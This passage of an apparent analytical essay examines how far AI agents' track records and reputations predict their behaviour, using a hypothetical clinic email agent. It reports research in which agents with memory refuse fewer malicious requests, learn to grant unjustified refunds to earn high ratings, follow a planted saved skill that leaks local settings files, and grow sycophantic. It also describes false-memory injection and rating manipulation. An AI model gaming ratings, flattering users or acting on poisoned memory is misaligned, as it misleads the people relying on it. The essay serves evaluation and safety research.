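Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to published safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would also pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. Kaur then compares pairs of possible rates. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, they multiply the odds by only 1.3. When the higher rate is below about 14 in a million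 and the lower is again half of it, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds. A clean record is therefore strong evidence only about common failures.

### Pooling the runs of many copies

For a stateless system, 3,000 clean runs by one copy support the same bound as one clean run by each of 3,000 copies, because the copies are identical. The whole record also applies to any new copy, whereas a clinic cannot use a previous receptionist's conduct to predict how a new one will behave.

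Pooling runs is valid only if they all use the same configuration. For example, a version of Wren that can attach files poses a different risk from one that only drafts replies.

Past inputs must also resemble those the system will receive later. Kaur compared two public safety tests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another but only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Without an argument linking the two kinds of input, a system with no observed failures on one could have any failure rate on the other. The real queries were mostly ordinary, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble deliberate attacks.

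Even without memory, a model's responses may not be independent of one another. The model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts, about half the responses had this problem. Responses to the same prompt evidently tend to go wrong together, so the 1,640 responses provide less evidence than 1,640 independent trials would. The card also doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate from it how often a user would receive one.

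Clinics can pool their records of Wren because every copy is the same, but this also means that every copy has the same flaws. Suppose that a phrase found in one email in 10,000 makes Wren attach the wrong file. A test of 3,000 emails would miss this flaw about 74% of the time. If clinics across the country then used Wren for a million emails a day, about 100 patients a day would receive the wrong file. If an insurer put the phrase in a standard letter, hundreds of clinics could make the same mistake on the same morning. Clinics with different systems would be less likely to make the same mistake at once, but they could not pool their records.

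### What memory does to the arithmetic

In Hu and colleagues' formula for an agent with memory, each action depends partly on what the agent retrieves from its store. The failure rate can therefore change with what is stored, and a track record is an average over the memory states the agents happened to pass through.

Ding and colleagues make a similar point about safety arguments. If an agent resets after each task, its designer only has to check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. If the agent keeps state between tasks, an old summary can override newer evidence just because the system retrieves it more readily.

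Suppose the 3,000 clean interactions came from 30 clinics, each with its own Wren that had answered 100 emails and remembered them. If one clinic's agent saves a misleading note, the note can affect all its later replies but nobody else's. The 100 replies from one clinic therefore partly repeat the same evidence. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect. With m interactions per agent, it is

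design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intra-class correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of total variation that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if the agents are interchangeable and 1 if each agent either always fails or never does.

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 3,000 clean interactions give an effective sample of 3,000/10.9, or about 275. The bound therefore weakens from 0.1% to 3/275, or about 1.1%.

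This figure is approximate because the design effect describes how clustering widens a margin of error, which differs somewhat from how clustering changes the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur calls the substitution a heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial model, which gives each agent its own failure rate. In this model, when ρ is 0.1 and failures are rare, an agent's tenth clean interaction counts for about half as much as its first, and its hundredth for about a twelfth. Each agent then contributes the equivalent of about 23 independent runs, which gives a total of 687 and a bound of about 0.44%.

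The next table gives both bounds for 30 agents with 100 clean interactions each.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1,508 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 275 | 1.1% | 0.44% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 59 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | about 10% | about 10% |

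The choice of ρ matters more than the choice of method, but a clean record can't be used to estimate ρ. Without failures there are no differences between agents to measure, so the analyst has to assume a value or borrow one from a similar system or a more common kind of error. Borrowing is risky because the amount of information in a dataset depends on the quantity being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows carried as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. A correlation that the clinics measured from Wren's spelling mistakes might not hold for its privacy breaches.

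Both methods also ignore the order of events. Only 30 of the 3,000 emails reached an agent that had already handled 99 others. Taken alone, those 30 clean replies put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate at that stage. None of the 3,000 emails tests an agent on its five-hundredth email, when its memory will hold material that no tested agent had.

An agent's past failures at a dangerous task can be weaker evidence that it will keep failing if it saves its progress between attempts, even if it gets no better at any single step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. In its example, evaluators start an agent ten times at each of four stages, and it fails all forty attempts. They want to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole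 task is at most 1%. The record supports that claim for 169 attempts in deployment if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps each stage it has passed.

An agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row. If its success rate at each stage is a small number p and it has B attempts, its chance of finishing is roughly Bp⁴. An agent that keeps its progress can collect the four successes at any point in the B attempts, so its chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24, which grows much faster as B increases. The model concerns progress on a task, but notes that let an agent resume where it stopped would have the same effect.

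Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also require that the success rates from the tests remain upper limits after every possible history, including anything in the agent's memory. A limit on the average success rate is not enough. Suppose every attempt succeeds when a hidden condition is present and fails otherwise, and the condition is present in a share r of deployments. Each stage would have a success rate of r in separate tests, which suggests a chance of r² that two stages both succeed, but the real chance is r. A stored note that influences all of an agent's later actions could be such a condition.

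### Experiments on accumulated experience

How much this matters depends on whether memory changes behaviour in practice. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed the same throughout. The agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% before the three rounds. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's earlier refusals were a poor guide to its later behaviour, although its model version had not changed.

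In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. None of the seven models they tested acted unsafely without the history, but with it they did so in 71.8% of cases on average, usually by repeating whatever had earned good ratings. In the medical example, the agent advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers designed the histories to elicit unsafe actions, so the experiment shows that memory can cause such behaviour but doesn't measure how often it would in ordinary use.

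The researchers also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A record that stopped at round 50 would have given no warning. The result illustrates how abruptly safety can change, but a single simulation with ten test queries at each point is weak evidence about when to expect a change.

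The coding result did not show whether the strategies themselves had weakened the agent's refusals or whether any longer prompt would have done so. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a group led from the Harbin Institute of Technology, have since tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only and then tested them on harmful ones. Every model carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. On harmful browser tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Some increases were small, such as 1.8 percentage points for the smallest model on one benchmark.

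As a control, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. In this version of the test, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with the experience and 38% with the extra instructions, close to its original 37%, so the content of the experience was responsible for the increase. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because agents learn from completed tasks how to proceed but never when to decline. Retrieving more entries made GPT-4o less safe, although each entry was harmless by itself. When the memory also held examples of refusals, the agents became safer but began to refuse harmless requests. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

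In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the role of memory by deleting everything between tasks except the agent's library of saved skills. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, the agent is asked in a new session only for the usual scripts, and it includes the one that leaks the files. The agent still follows the saved procedure after the original instruction has been deleted, and the procedure may also misstate what the user approved.

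The benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks, in which malicious tasks alternate with related harmless ones before a final session of three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in the final session. The other six did not, since a saved skill causes harm only if the agent retrieves it and acts on it. These results do not measure how often such harm would occur in ordinary use, because attackers planted the bad experience and every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. For one agent, checking skills at both saving and retrieval cut harm in the final session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

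### Memory and agreement with the user

Memory can also make a system more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with its user than to be accurate. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without information from these conversations, and used a language model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable. A memory profile of the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with the profile but became 25% more agreeable with the raw conversations. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. The effect depends on the model and the form of memory, so a deployer cannot assume that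 a result for one combination holds for another.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that a model adopted a user's mistaken views much more often when it had notes from a memory product than when it had the full chat history. The benchmark consists of synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view about science, medicine or morality, followed by a question on the subject. It measures how often a model that answered correctly without any context switches to the user's mistaken answer. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full chat history, 41.2% with notes from the memory product Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. On science and medicine the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

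Bensal and colleagues trace most of the difference to how these products select what to store. They tend to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the assistant's criticism of the mistaken view made almost no difference to later sycophancy, but if the user then admitted the mistake, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Replacing the extracted notes with summaries that included both sides of the conversation reduced sycophancy from 41.0% to 12.8%, without any loss on a separate test of recall. A model's track record with one memory product may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour with another.

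*PersistBench* (2026) has 200 test cases for the same problem, and none of their questions ask for the user's point of view. It distinguishes between agreeing with a stored belief, flattering a user's self-image and deferring to expertise the user claims to have. A deployer could use such categories to find out which kind of stored information makes its agent unreliable.

### When memory makes an agent more reliable

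Memory also lets corrections persist. A stateless Wren that misreads a dentist's abbreviation will keep misreading it until someone changes the configuration. With memory, one correction may be enough, and Wren's early mistakes will then make it look less reliable than it now is. So accumulated memory can make a record too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

Bensal and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 memories of users who were right. When the model had first answered a moral question wrongly, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led it to the correct answer about 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the full chat history. The margins of error were wide because the model makes few mistakes on these questions. On science and medicine questions, correct memories corrected about 40% of wrong answers. The model's tendency to trust memory produces both these corrections and its sycophancy.

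Skills bring similar benefits and risks. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, 15 of the 21 combinations completed more of the harmless tasks after learning, and 17 carried out more of the malicious ones. A supplier that measured only the harmless tasks would report an improvement in most cases.

Screening can reduce this conflict. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a method that tries to refute a proposed memory update before the agent adopts it. The best settings produced gains of roughly 9–12%, had harmful updates at 2.5–4.5%, and typically needed 20 to 40 checks per proposed update.

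Some systems go further and revise the memory software itself. They test it on a set of questions, diagnose the failures, change the design and keep any change that raises the score. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this process four times for each of several methods on a test of memory for long conversations. EvolveMem gained 9.5 points on average on questions it had not practised on. MemPro gained 16.2 points on its practice questions but only 3.8 on the others. A track record that includes the cases an agent learned from will therefore tend to overstate how well the agent handles new ones.

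The gains also levelled off. Later revisions repaired fewer answers than early ones but kept breaking correct answers, mainly because each change affected a component that all questions shared. In all but two of the settings that Fang and colleagues studied, late revisions broke at least as many answers as they repaired. When the researchers modified MemPro to retest each revision and compare the answers it repaired with those it broke, accuracy on new questions rose by a further 3 to 5 points, and results varied much less from run to run.

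### Changes behind an unchanged name

A supplier can replace the model behind a product, or the system behind a memory service, without changing the name. Customers may then continue to rely on a record that describes a system no longer running. Bensal and colleagues did not control the inner workings of the hosted products they tested, so they reported that their experiments took place in March 2026 and based their explanations on their own comparisons. Jain and colleagues identified their chatbot's model by a dated version, GPT 4.1 Mini-2025-04-14, which is far more informative than a brand name.

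A deployer that receives no notice of changes can check for them by rerunning a fixed set of test inputs at intervals. If a replacement would alter 3% of the answers, 100 inputs have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one difference. However, a difference does not prove that the system has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random and an unchanged system can also give different answers.

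Fang and colleagues measured this variation by retesting the same memory systems unchanged. About 3% of results switched between right and wrong for some methods, and about 10% for others. Very little of this came from the grader. With MemPro's starting system, grading the same answers twice changed 0.4% of results, while generating new answers from the same memory changed 7.5%. A deployer therefore has to measure how often its system's results change when the same test is repeated before it can interpret a difference in results.

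The statistical plan in *ANI-Gamut* includes a suitable method, McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs whose results differ between two conditions. If nothing has changed, new failures and new successes should be about equally common. A split at least as uneven as twelve new failures to two new successes would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time, so it would justify an investigation.

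Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure requires many more tests. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,679 prompts before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A small set of test inputs can therefore show that a supplier has changed something long before anyone can tell whether the new system is more dangerous. Matching results don't prove that the model is the same, since it may behave differently on inputs that the deployer didn't test.

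If an agent has memory, the deployer also has to work out whether a change in its behaviour comes from a replaced model or from ordinary learning. It can save a copy of the memory, run the tests on that copy and discard whatever the tests add. Feeding the old conversations into a fresh agent is not a good substitute. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt EvolveMem's memory from the same conversations with the same code, 17% of the results changed, about five times as many as when the system answered twice from one memory. Two agents with the same software and history can therefore behave differently. Once the deployer finds a real change, it needs to start a new record, and an institution that approved the old system may want to examine the new one.

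### What a track record should state

Current disclosures rarely contain enough information for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur proposes a standard form with these figures and a description of how the testers chose their inputs.

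For an agent with memory, the record also has to describe the memory and the number of separate agents. The 30 clinics' supplier could publish Wren's results as follows.

| Item | What the supplier would report |
|---|---|
| **Configuration** | Dated model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory software, with every change during the period |
| **Period** | 1 March to 31 May 2026 |
| **Type of task** | Replies to patients about appointments; no requests for medical records |
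| **Memory state** | Empty at the start; never more than 100 emails; no resets |
| **Distinct agents** | 30 agents, each with 100 emails and its own memory |
| **Result** | No disclosures of another patient's data in 3,000 replies |

A clinic could then see that the 0.1% bound depends on treating the replies as independent, and that a correlation of 0.1 raises it to between about 0.4% and 1.1%, depending on the method. It could also see that the record includes no requests for medical records, the emails most likely to cause the breach it fears. The supplier could keep its agents within the tested range by clearing their memories after every 100 emails, but the agents would then lose their users' corrections.

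## Reputation as an incentive for AI agents

A track record can also influence the conduct it describes. If clinics check Wren's past results before choosing it, its supplier gains business from good results and loses it from bad ones, so the supplier has a reason to keep the results good. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that this incentive cannot work for agents built on language models. Whether they are right depends partly on what an agent remembers, but more on who is responsible for it.

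The incentive works through a feedback loop. After a sale on eBay, the buyer rates it, and the site adds the rating to the seller's record. Later buyers use that record to decide how far to trust the seller and whether to order, and their orders lead to new ratings. Some platforms also impose their own penalties, as Uber does when it removes drivers whose ratings fall below a threshold.

People respond to such records. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two eBay studies in which negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some kinds of goods, although positive comments had no clear effect. In laboratory games that Nowak and Sigmund (2005) review in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, players were much more likely to give money to a stranger when they knew that others would hear about it. But ratings tend to rise over time. Hu, Rong and Van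 Kleek report that about 95% of listings on one large platform have near-top scores, so a high score distinguishes few of them.

### Eight conditions

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek draw on biology, game theory, economics and computer science for a list of eight conditions that the loop needs:

- **Persistent identity:** the agent that earned the ratings is the one that customers meet later.
- **Behavioural continuity:** its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
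- **Iteration:** it comes back for further dealings, so it has future business to lose.
- **Memory:** both the agent and the community keep a record of past dealings and penalties.
- **Observability:** other people can see what the agent does or get reliable reports of it.
- **Sanction sensitivity:** a bad reputation costs the agent something, and the cost changes its behaviour.
- **Costly identity:** a fresh name is expensive.
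- **Social learning:** others see what happens to offenders and adjust their own conduct.

They consider all eight necessary and trace them to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to duplicate. Two of the mathematical results they rely on support weaker conclusions than they draw.

### How well others must know the record

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), players meet in random pairs and do not expect to meet the same partner again. One player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Some players never help. Others, called discriminators, help unless they know that their partner refused to help somebody last time. If q is the probability that a player knows a partner's reputation, cooperation can be stable only if

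q > c/b

Suppose clinics' agents check referrals for one another, and each check costs the agent doing it $1 in computing and saves the other agent $5. The cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.2, so for reputation to sustain this cooperation, an agent must have access to the reputations of more than a fifth of the agents it meets.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek present this condition as sufficient, but Nowak and Sigmund also require that enough players be discriminators at the start and that the average number of rounds exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). That threshold is about 2.3 rounds if the agents know half of their partners' reputations, and 9 if they know only a quarter. An agent whose operator renamed it after every second round would fall short in both cases.

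Reputation also becomes harder to sustain as the group grows. In one set of simulations, about ten onlookers saw each interaction. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population when it had 20 members, 47% when it had 50 and 18% when it had 100. An open market for agents would be far larger, so it would need a shared register of conduct to replace the onlookers.

### The price of cheap names

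Friedman and Resnick study a game in which anyone can take a new name for free. In each period, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

If names were permanent, players could punish known cheats and achieve almost full cooperation. With free names, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The community can discourage this by making newcomers pay dues: established players cheat them part of the time, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway. An established name is then worth more than a fresh one. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than this. The average payoff per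 period is about

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 under permanent names. If players stay for ten periods on average, the loss is about 5%. If they stay for four, it is about 14%.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek write that cooperation collapses when names are free, but in this model it survives, although honest newcomers are treated as suspects. With AI agents, this problem would grow with turnover, and many honest agents would be under suspicion in a market where agents lasted for only a few jobs. What newcomers must do to earn trust also has to be in proportion to what they could later gain by cheating. Every deal in the model is the same size, whereas a real agent could complete hundreds of tiny jobs in a few hours, earn an excellent rating and then cheat on one large payment.

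An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would exclude poorer participants. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person only one certificate per market. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify a name without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. This would suit AI agents only if the intermediary issued one certificate per owner, because anyone who copies an agent can copy its certificate too.

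### How a reputation comes apart from behaviour

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek base their case on how agents are built. An operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory separately while keeping the agent's name. The agent's character is also easy to change. They cite findings that giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic, and that therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained persona about seven times as fast. The model's weights don't change in use, so a penalty doesn't change them. External memory could store the lesson, but an operator can wipe it and an attacker can corrupt it. One attack, MINJA, planted false memories with 98.2% success. Copying an agent also costs almost nothing.

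They describe three ways these features let an agent's reputation stop matching its behaviour. In the first, the operator swaps the configuration. Wren's supplier could move it to a cheaper model and keep its 4.9-star rating. This needn't be dishonest, since cloud providers routinely update models without resetting ratings.

An operator can also discard an agent's identity. After the leak of the patient's records, the supplier could close Wren's account and offer the same software under the name Robin. If Wren has memory, the supplier can copy all of it to Robin, and so drop the bad name while keeping what the agent has learned.

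The third case is cloning. A rival could query Wren until it had enough answers to train an imitation, then alter the imitation and sell it to clinics that recognise the behaviour. This is the weakest of the three ways to launder a reputation, because the clone doesn't receive Wren's ratings. The configuration swap is the hardest for customers to guard against, because nothing in the public record changes. Clinics can at least treat Robin as a newcomer, because it looks like one.

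Some of the evidence for this case is thin. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek treat Perrier and Bennett's identifiability scores of zero as direct confirmation that agents cannot keep a stable identity, but those scores came from a single outdated model.

### Stable conduct or learning from sanctions

A frozen, stateless agent easily meets the condition of behavioural continuity, but it cannot learn from sanctions. A one-star review in March has no effect on what the agent does in April unless somebody changes its configuration.

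A stateful agent may do the reverse. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stores its past work with reward scores and retrieves highly rewarded experiences when it takes on new tasks. Bad reviews could steer such an agent away from whatever earned them, but each lesson also changes the agent that older reviews describe. The agent may also learn to please reviewers instead of doing the job properly, as Shao and colleagues' simulated customer-service agent did with refunds.

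In a thought experiment by Hu, Rong and Van Kleek about a "virtual jail", an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent produces contrite sentences and promises to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. The argument is convincing for a stateless agent, but with persistent memory, the lesson lasts until somebody deletes it. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek object that such memory is really someone else's database. That is often true, but for reputation to work as an incentive, the stored lesson only has to change what the agent does. Whether anyone can punish an agent in a fuller sense is a separate question.

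Reputation may improve how AI agents behave even if no individual agent learns. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 simulations, every player keeps one strategy for life, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. In one run with 100 players, everyone followed the same rule after 166 generations, helping anyone whose score was not negative. A population of frozen agents could improve in the same way if customers abandoned poorly rated configurations and operators made more copies of well-rated ones. This would work only if sanctions affected whoever decides which agents run, usually the operator.

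### Whether the operator's brand is enough

A company that expects to sell Wren for years has a reason to correct its mistakes, whether or not Wren remembers them. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek accept that today's services have identifiable operators who can be penalized. They expect penalties to become less effective as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of a long chain is blamed for decisions they could hardly control. Some agents may have no operator at all. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek point to software on public blockchains that already controls its own wallets.

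They also consider the objection that corporations have reputations without having bodies. They reply that shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. The same reasoning implies that reputation can be an incentive for an agent whose owner bears the losses, so their argument applies fully only to agents that have no owner or whose owner can't be found.

Even so, a brand is a crude incentive. If one clinic's Wren has stored a bad note in its memory, that clinic's complaint will barely affect the national average. A leak that no patient traces to Wren does the supplier no harm, and a supplier that is about to close has little future business to protect.

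The supplier could also sell the name. Friedman and Resnick summarise two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In the first, from 1999, skilled sellers can pass their names on to less skilled ones, which makes a good name a weaker sign of skill but not a worthless one. In the second, from 2000, the chance to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to behave well up to the end. If both effects applied to Wren, its supplier would protect the name until the sale, and the buyer could then run a worse system under it. Clinics could account for this only if they knew about the sale.

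### ERC-8004 and its ratings

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and compatible networks. It provides separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. The first version of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) tied an agent's identity to a web domain and a blockchain address, both of which its holder could change.

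In a later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the identity is a token that the owner can transfer. The token links to a registration file that the owner can edit. The file contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services, but it has no required field for the model, instructions or memory. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer called this a big gap, since an agent can behave very differently on another model.

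When an owner sells the token, the ratings go with it. The blockchain records the transfer, so a careful customer can discount the older ratings, but the blockchain would not record a sale of the company that owns the wallet or a change of the agent's model.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected registrations and feedback on three networks from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared a service. A third registry, for independent checks, was not yet in operation.

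Of about 155,000 feedback records, at least 98.7% on each network included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another wallet.

The standard summary of an agent's feedback is a plain average, and a single rating can take almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one new rating of about −155,000 would have reduced the average to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this particular trick, but an attacker could still add several top ratings. To raise the average of n ratings from m to a threshold τ, the attacker needs

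k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs just one to reach 90. On all three networks, one was also enough for the median agent. It cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received 70 cents in payments.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities. They flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from a common source: 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Shared funding is circumstantial evidence, because one exchange or platform may fund the wallets of unrelated users. However, reviewers in the largest groups also reviewed many agents in turn, leaving the same scores and labels. Without the flagged feedback, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on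 Base would have no ratings left. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether the manipulation cost anyone money.

These results have little to do with language models or memory. A register of human freelancers would be just as easy to manipulate if names were free, reviews were unverified and scores were plain averages. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a payment or task, replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean, and limiting the combined influence of wallets with a common funder. They also recommend making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it.

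*AgentValve* (2026) addresses the related problem that a high score does not limit how much a buyer can lose. In its design, honest agents set how much trust they extend to other parts of a network, and a dishonest agent cannot increase that amount by creating more identities.

### "Know Your Agent" and the Agent Record

"Know Your Agent" schemes take their name from the "Know Your Customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are. A scheme that closely followed the banking model would tie each agent to a verified person or company. This would make it much harder to discard an identity, because Wren's supplier could rename Wren more easily than it could rename itself. The scheme would not reveal a configuration swap, since the same verified company could change Wren's model overnight.

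Hu, Rong and Van Kleek make the same criticism of a proposal to give agents permanent identifiers, like aircraft tail numbers. Modifying an aircraft requires new certification and leaves physical traces, but an operator can modify an agent without either.

*The Agent Record* (IETF, 2026) is a working draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not itself a standard. It separates three properties that an agent's past can have:

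- **Continuity of identity:** whoever acts under a name today controls the same cryptographic signing key as before, or a successor key that the log records.
- **Integrity of history:** nobody has rewritten, reordered or selectively deleted the log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. The registry regularly signs a summary of the log, and independent witnesses countersign it.
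- **Integrity of memory:** the agent's stored notes are identical to the ones it saved. The registry keeps only a hash of the notes, and anyone who has the notes can recompute it and compare.

An agent could have all three properties and still behave badly. A matching hash proves that Wren's note is unchanged, but the note may have been false from the start. The operator can replace both the model and the instructions while keeping the same key. If a platform holds the key, an unbroken sequence of signatures shows only that the platform has stayed in control. The draft therefore requires registries to disclose who holds each key. It also forbids them from combining other parties' statements about an agent into a single reputation score, so customers have to read the record and judge for themselves.

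The draft's founding registry serves more than 600 agents. As of August 2026, no outside developer had rebuilt the verification software from the draft alone.

### Configuration binding and the daily reset

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek propose configuration binding as a defence against silent swaps. It ties the agent's identity to a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and memory. A change to any of them triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. The operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the configuration is unchanged without revealing its contents.

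Resetting reputation whenever the fingerprint changes suits a stateless agent, whose fingerprint changes only when somebody alters the configuration. A stateful agent may write to its memory every day, and if the fingerprint includes memory, each write would reset its reputation. Leaving memory out would avoid these resets but miss large changes in behaviour, such as the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found in their coding agent. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek acknowledge that how finely to bind the configuration is an open problem.

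A developer who writes as mdproctor faced this dilemma when designing trust scores for agents, and chose names such as "claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1", which give the model family, the role and a major version number. The developer keeps the configuration's hash as evidence of drift, but it doesn't affect the trust score. Adjusted prompts and new memories leave the version unchanged. A redefined role, new authority to make decisions or much looser restrictions start a new version, which has a neutral score of 0.5 and inherits nothing from the old one.

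| Identifier | What it is tied to | What can change beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| **ERC-8004 token** | A registry entry that its owner can sell | Owner, model, instructions, tools and memory |
| **"Know Your Agent" check** | A verified person or company | Every technical part, and the number of copies |
| **Agent Record key** | Whoever controls the signing key | Model, instructions and tools; also memory, if someone records a new hash |
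| **Full configuration hash** | The exact model, instructions, tools and memory | The owner |
| **Versioned role name** | A role and version number that the operator assigns | Model version within the family, minor instructions and memory |

The versioned name lets the operator decide whether an update is major or minor. The operator gains by calling a risky update minor, or by calling a trivial one major when the old score is bad. An independent registry could make the decision instead. It could record hashes of the model, instructions and tools, and periodically run a fixed set of tests on a copy of the agent's memory. The ratings would carry over as long as the test results stayed within a range agreed in advance. A small set of tests would still miss rare failures, so the registry might also give old ratings less weight as the memory grew.

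## Whether the system itself can be held responsible or punished

Bad ratings cost Wren's supplier business, but the patient whose records went astray may also want to know whether Wren itself is to blame. If Wren is stateless, there is a short argument that it cannot be:

1. An agent is responsible for a past act only if it is the same agent that performed the act.
2. It is the same agent only if it remembers the act or is psychologically continuous with the agent that performed it.
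3. Once an interaction ends, a stateless system neither remembers it nor has any psychological continuity with the system that took part in it.
4. So a stateless system cannot be responsible later for what it did.

If the argument is sound, giving Wren a notebook would remove this obstacle to blaming it, and erasing the notebook would clear it.

It is hard to dispute that the agent blamed for an act must be the same agent that committed it. Employers often pay for their employees' mistakes, but that is liability rather than blame.

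The claim that a stateless system has no psychological continuity is weaker. Continuity normally includes character as well as memory, and a frozen model has the same dispositions in September as it had in March. The argument therefore rules out holding the model version responsible only if continuity means memory alone. It is easier to test whether responsibility requires memory by looking at people who forget, since philosophers and courts have long argued about them.

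### Locke's forensic person and Reid's brave officer

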